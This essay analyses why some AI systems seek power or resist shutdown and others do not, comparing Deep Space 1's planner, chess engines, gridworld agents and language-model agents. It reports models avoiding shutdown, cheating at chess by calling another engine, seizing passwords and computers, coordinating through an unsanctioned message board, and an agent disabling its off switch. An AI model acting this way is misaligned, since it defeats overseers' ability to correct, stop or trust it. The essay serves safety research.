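| Remote Agent on Deep Space 1 | A mission profile from operators | Devices, power, direction | Its next planning session, but not the disabling command | A real spacecraft | About a day | Replanning and rationing power, both built in |
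| Cluneplayer | Scores in the game's rules | One game | Neither | Legal moves | One match | Mobility, built in; valuable pieces, worked out |
| CadiaPlayer | Scores in the game's rules | One game | Neither | Legal moves | One match | Options, but only where they win points |
| AlphaZero | Fixed in training | One board game | Neither | Legal moves | Until retraining | Not measured |
| XLand agent | A formula | Learned: rooms, objects, players | Its body, but no off switch | Simulated objects and players | Two minutes | Tagging rivals; no avoidance of traps |
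| o1-preview playing chess | An English sentence | Learned: chess, files, programs | Probably both, in general terms | A command line | One game | Expert help, in some trials |
| Models in the shutdown tests | English instructions | Learned, very broad | Both; a message announces the shutdown | A command line | One list of problems | Avoiding shutdown while work remained |
| OpenAI's agents in ExploitGym | English instructions | Learned: software, networks, the test itself | Their own runs and budgets | A test network, then the internet | Up to several days | Passwords, computers, tools; little self-preservation |

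The number of goals a system accepts is a poor predictor of its result in the last column. The XLand agent accepted an enormous number of goals, but the most harmful thing it did was tag other players.

The systems near the bottom of the table have more knowledge, access, skill and training than those at the top, so we can't tell from the table alone which of these matters. The most useful evidence comes from systems that don't fit this pattern and from small experiments that change one thing at a time.

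### The space a system searches

In *The fantasies around “basic AI drives”*, a 2018 blog post for Responsible Intelligent Systems, Jan Broersen of Utrecht University argues that Omohundro's bank-robbing chess robot is impossible by definition. A chess program's designers define the space it searches, the game of chess, and its goal has meaning only within that space. Robbing a bank isn't a move in chess, so the program can't rate it as good or bad, and more computing power won't change that. Broersen thinks this is true whether the program uses logical rules, neural networks or evolution.

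This fits the planners and board-game players very well. Broersen also grants that a program with a wider search space could find the tactics Omohundro describes, though he thinks assuming such a space begs the question. He argues that people who teach chess to a military drone that can identify and kill combatants shouldn't be surprised when it kills its opponent. That was a fair answer to a warning about chess programs, but it is less reassuring now that people ask language models with command-line access to win at chess.

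Broersen doubted that anyone could specify a manageable search space as general as human intelligence. Nobody had to specify one for language models, because they learned about files, money and people from text.

In the online discussion *Chess bots do not have goals*, a staff member of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which has long warned that advanced AI could kill everyone, argues that chess programs are safe because they can take so few actions, not because they lack goals. Someone could check every possible output in advance. A chess move is roughly a pair of squares, so there are about 64 × 63, or 4,032, possible moves. A 40-character command drawn from the 95 characters on an ordinary keyboard has more than 10⁷⁹ possibilities.

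Having few possible outputs doesn't by itself make a system safe, since a missile launcher may have only two. Chess moves are safe because each one changes only the board. The original poster replies that safety depends on how narrow the training is. On this view, a language model trained to play chess would not acquire a wider desire to win, because nothing in the training would reward one. The o1-preview case can't settle the disagreement, because both its training and its possible actions were broad.

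Designers can also be wrong about the space they have defined. How We Get to Next's *Animals vs Robots* describes an experiment in which the researchers Bird and Layzell used an evolutionary program to design a circuit that would produce an oscillating signal. They expected an oscillator, but the program built a radio. The tracks on the circuit board acted as an antenna that picked up a faint signal from nearby machines, and the transistors amplified it.

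Bird and Layzell had not included those machines in the search, but the program scored circuits by how they behaved in real hardware, so anything that affected the hardware could affect the score. LAMA evaluates plans by its model, so nothing outside the model can affect how it compares them. Similar surprises also happen entirely in software. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (2018), a collection of anecdotes from researchers, reports that evolution sometimes reveals hidden bugs in their code.

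A game-playing program could in principle do something similar. Suppose its network controls how widely the search spreads, and the operating system closes other programs when memory runs out. If using up the memory early leaves more for the search later, the program will play better and training will reinforce this behavior. The program would then take resources from other programs without representing them. Broersen's argument is therefore right about a search whose score depends only on a model, but it isn't true by definition of a system that learns from what happens on a real machine.

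### Whether the old systems were just weak

Chess engines are the best evidence against the idea that the early systems didn't seek power because they weren't good enough at anything. Stockfish and AlphaZero play far better than any person, but their extra skill only produced better moves. The planners also stayed within their models, even though they could make very long plans.

A very weak system can also learn to disable its off switch. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) tested learning agents in worlds of at most 10 by 10 squares. In one of them, an agent gets 50 points for reaching a goal and loses a point for every step. The direct route crosses a tile that has a 50% chance of holding the agent there until the episode ends, after 100 steps. A button away from that route disables this off switch.

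Suppose the direct route takes 10 steps and the route past the button takes 14. Going directly scores 40 half the time and −100 the other half, an average of −30. Pressing the button first always scores 36.

An agent called A2C learned to press the button because pressing it led to more reward, which training reinforced. A2C did not plan, and it had not been trained on text about machines that fear death. Its network had only two hidden layers of 100 units each. Another agent, Rainbow, had a network of the same size but did not press the button.

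Whether something like self-preservation appeared depended on a detail of how each agent learns. When the tile interrupts an agent that is trying to go left, it replaces that move with a move up, and the agent stays where it is. Rainbow learns that going up is useless there, but it still estimates that going left would lead to the goal, so interruptions don't lower its estimate for the direct route. A2C learns from the rewards it actually receives, including the losses after an interruption. Leike and colleagues had to change their code slightly to make Rainbow learn from the replacement move instead of the move it had chosen.

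A system can also look safer than it is because it is weak. In *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, Çağatan and Zhao (2026) gave language models the same worlds as text, without explaining the goal or the rewards. One model, Qwen3-235B-Thinking, scored about 41 on the hidden safety measure for interruptions, roughly the maximum. But it had mistaken the interruption tile for an item to collect. It walked onto the tile, and when the shutdown came, it concluded that the item "must have been picked up". Its score is therefore not evidence of what it would do if it understood the tile.

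Skill matters more once a system has broad knowledge and access to real systems. The attack on Hugging Face required agents able to find working passwords and exploit software flaws, which an older model such as GPT-3.5 could hardly have done. Lack of skill is therefore a good explanation for why early language models were harmless, though not for why chess engines are.

### Whether a system represents its own situation

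Eliezer Yudkowsky puts the threshold at what he calls strategic awareness. *Big picture awareness* describes this as an AI understanding that it is an AI, that it runs on a computer, that it is surrounded by programmers, and that the wider world is relevant to its goals. Once the AI also understands that it can't act after the computer shuts down, Yudkowsky expects that it will by default look for ways to prevent a shutdown. If it can model the programmers' beliefs and goals, it may also look for ways to keep them from deciding to shut it down, including deceiving them.

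*Investigating the role of agency in AI x-risk* gives a related definition from the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith, which requires that the models a system plans with represent, reasonably accurately, what would follow from gaining and keeping power over people and the world. This definition is more useful for comparing the systems, because a system can represent itself without representing anything it would gain from power. The Perseverance rover's planner does this when it schedules its own computer's sleep.

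*Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) addresses the same gap more generally. It contrasts the agents of traditional theory, which act on the world from outside, with agents that are part of it. An embedded agent has to reason about itself as a physical system whose parts can change or work against each other. Every system in the table is embedded, because each runs on a computer that someone could unplug, but LAMA plans as if it were outside the world described in its domain file.

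In another of the tiny worlds, an agent was worse at protecting itself because it failed to account for changes to itself. The world contains gold worth 50 points and a flask of whisky worth 5. After drinking the whisky, the agent moves at random most of the time and takes much longer to reach the gold. Rainbow drank it. Its learning rule estimates the value of a state as if the agent will act well from then on, which is very unlikely after the whisky. A version of Rainbow with a learning rule called Sarsa, which takes the agent's actual behaviour into account, learned to avoid the flask.

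When Yudkowsky wrote, machine-learning systems seemed nowhere near being able to reason usefully about their situation, but that has changed. Gemini's written reasoning in DeepMind's shutdown experiment connected the shutdown to the model's unfinished task, and OpenAI's agents predicted how a scorer would examine their records.

The evidence for Yudkowsky's prediction that systems resist shutdown by default is mixed. Gemini rarely complied with a shutdown it had not been warned about, which seems to support the prediction. But it always complied when the instructions were clear enough, and some of OpenAI's agents gave up their own runs for one another. Strategic awareness evidently makes resistance to shutdown possible, but whether it happens depends heavily on the model and its instructions.

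### The size and length of the goal

Eric Drexler, an engineer known for his early work on nanotechnology, thinks people have exaggerated how many goals lead to power-seeking. In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), he accepts that resources and survival would be useful for a wide range of goals, but only if those goals have indefinite scope and duration. Google's translation system has no goal beyond translating the sentence it is given, however intelligent it becomes. For a bounded task, pursuing long-term subgoals would waste resources, and developers could train systems not to pursue them.

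Drexler also uses Bostrom's orthogonality thesis to argue against the broad version of instrumental convergence. If almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any goal, then a superintelligent system can have a small goal. Bostrom would agree, but he thinks even modest goals can be dangerous, so the two disagree mainly about how much a small goal reduces the danger.

The table only partly supports Drexler. Winning one chess game is a small goal, but o1-preview sometimes ran a second chess engine to get its moves. Finding one flag is also a small goal, but OpenAI's agents gained control of other people's computers while trying to do it. An agent can still be shut down before it finishes a short task, or need something it doesn't have.

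The size of the goal seems to affect how far an agent goes. Claude Mythos 5 stopped looking for money once it found a free e-mail service. An agent whose goal was to have as many accounts as possible, for as long as possible, would have had no such stopping point.

Agents with short goals will probably hoard less and resist less between tasks, but they may still do either during a task. The benefit also mostly disappears when people give agents longer goals.

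### Habits that training adds or removes

Training is the most likely reason for differences between models that have the same goal, broadly similar knowledge and the same access, such as those that played CheatBench's board games. None of the explanations so far accounts for these differences.

Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, calls a machine a "pseudo-agent" if it pushes toward a goal but doesn't always do whatever would best achieve it. Her extreme example is a machine made entirely of rules such as "if in the hallway, move north". With enough good rules, it might tidy a house reliably, but it wouldn't look for strange new ways to do so, and nothing in its design would push it to become a more consistent agent.

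Grace points out that perfect utility maximisation requires more computation than any physical system can do, so all real agents fall short of it. How far they fall short is an empirical question. She also expects buyers to prefer systems that give them most of what they want without harmful side effects, though some of those effects will harm people other than the buyer.

This fits the chess results better than Omohundro's account of a system that uses every means helpful to its goal, because o1-preview did not tamper with the game in most of its trials.

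Habits can also lead agents to do things that no goal requires. The agent in the maze collected keys after the keys had become useless, and the agents in the Stuttgart and Oxford study protected a partner they were supposed to switch off. An owner who checked only whether power would help with the task would have missed both problems.

This explanation can account for any result after the fact, because researchers can attribute cheating to a habit learned in training and the absence of cheating to restraint learned the same way. It yields a prediction only when researchers measure a habit in one setting and use it to forecast behaviour in another. Such forecasts won't always be easy, since DeepSeek V4 Pro got opposite results in CheatBench's board games and writing task.

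### Limited services or a powerful search

Drexler also proposes building a collection of limited services, which could give people very broad abilities without one general agent. In his 2018 talk *Reframing superintelligence*, he describes a service as a task that a system performs with bounded time and resources.

His main example is engineering. One component discusses the design with people and turns their wishes into an informal description. Another translates this into technical specifications. A third generates candidate designs, simulates them and scores the results. The best designs are then screened before anyone builds them. No component has the job of improving itself or producing the best possible state of the world. Developers would also select against components that spent effort on anything outside their tasks, because such components would be less efficient.

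Drexler argues that these services can have broad knowledge of the world and still perform a narrow task, as when a translator needs to know about physics or politics to translate a book. This is an important difference from Broersen, who thinks a chess program is safe because its world is narrow.

Systems that give advice need special care, because one that maximises results can gain by manipulating its client. Suppose plan A would make 100 paperclips but has a 10% chance of acceptance, while plan B would make 60 and has a 90% chance. A system that maximises the expected number of paperclips will recommend B, which has an expected yield of 54 (0.9 × 60), over A, which has 10 (0.1 × 100). It could also raise the expected yield of either plan by making it sound better than it is. Drexler proposes scoring each plan on what would happen if the client accepted it. Plan A then scores 100 and plan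 B scores 60, and persuading the client doesn't raise either score.

Bostrom had already given the main argument against relying on such systems in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. According to the study guide SuperSummary, he warned that tools may seem safe while their powerful internal searches discover dangerous solutions or develop agent-like behaviour nobody planned. On this argument, a search with no goals of its own can still be dangerous if it finds a plan that scores well and does harm, and a more powerful search will consider more such plans.

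This has already happened on a small scale in the softbot example, where the shortest way to free disk space is to delete a thesis. Drexler's way of scoring advice wouldn't help, because a plan to delete the thesis does free the space if the user accepts it. He acknowledges that avoiding bad plans depends on how well the system generates and assesses its options.

Explaining the plan to a person may not help enough either. *Tools versus agents* describes a tool that ranks plans by whether people in the future would agree that the plan's summary was good. If agreement is defined carelessly, the top plan could be to kill everyone, summarised as "cure all humans". The example is extreme, but any short summary of a 1,000-step plan leaves things out.

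Bostrom's argument applies less strongly to tools that don't search for plans. *Superintelligence 16 tool AIs*, a reading guide to that part of his book, suggests a tool that describes the main consequences of a plan you give it. It would select its answers for accuracy, not for their effect on the world. It could be extremely useful, although a person would have to think of the plan.

Drexler and Bostrom disagree less than this suggests. Drexler also warns that a system with internet access and the goal of moving as much money as possible into certain accounts might bet against a company, then crash a power grid to profit from the company's fall. In a later update, *Reframing superintelligence LLMs 4 years*, he expects that dangerous superintelligent agents could emerge fairly easily, perhaps unavoidably, in a world of AI services.

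Drexler's design is better, but Bostrom explains more clearly what can go wrong with it. The design depends on people checking plans before anyone carries them out, and they will be tempted to skip this step when it slows them down. The attack on Hugging Face involved roughly 17,600 actions in two and a half days, or about one every 12 seconds, which is too fast for any person to review. Limits on a service also work only if something outside it enforces them. OpenAI's agents had limited tasks and budgets, as services do, but they pooled their efforts through a message board that wasn't supposed to exist.

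### Why Deep Space 1 did not seek more control

Remote Agent controlled an actual spacecraft and had a detailed model of most of the equipment it needed, but it never tried to extend its control or avoid interruption. This is the strongest evidence against the view that real control and a detailed model are enough to produce power-seeking.

None of the planner's possible plans gave it more electrical power than the forecast allowed, and no activity was meant to block the disabling command. The planner's weakness doesn't explain the results. It needed up to 90 minutes to schedule at most 25 activities, but a faster planner with the same model would have produced the same kind of schedule sooner.

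Its goals were small, but interruption still mattered because the system had objectives left to meet when controllers ended the first run early. A human operator with the same instructions could easily have seen the interruption as an obstacle.

The planner scheduled its own next planning session, so the lack of a self-representation cannot explain the results either. Broersen's argument comes closer but also needs correcting, because the search space already contained an action that could delay interruption. Photographing an asteroid turned the main antenna away from Earth, but the planner chose to do this only to get the pictures.

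The model did not predict that controllers might end the run, that this would stop the engine, or that turning the antenna away would delay them. The parcel robot covers its switch only because its model makes the three equivalent predictions.

This explanation fits the difficult cases better than the alternatives do. A stronger chess engine doesn't acquire the missing connections by searching more positions. Gemini stopped avoiding shutdown after it had submitted its answers, because the shutdown no longer affected its task. An agent that learns by trial and error can acquire the connection from experience, as A2C did when it learned to press the button without a model that predicted interruptions.

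Knowledge and access determine which subgoals a language model could pursue, but its training and instructions strongly affect how often it pursues them. A model can make all three connections and not act on them, or it can act to protect another system when its goal gives it no reason to.

The evidence from Deep Space 1 is also limited. Remote Agent made only two short runs, and neither was designed to test for power-seeking. A better test would put the planner in a ground simulator, add the three missing predictions to its model, and compare it with a language model controlling the same simulated spacecraft. If the only way to finish the thrust were to turn the antenna away, that would be the only plan the planner could return. The language model might do the same, or it might request more time from the controllers.
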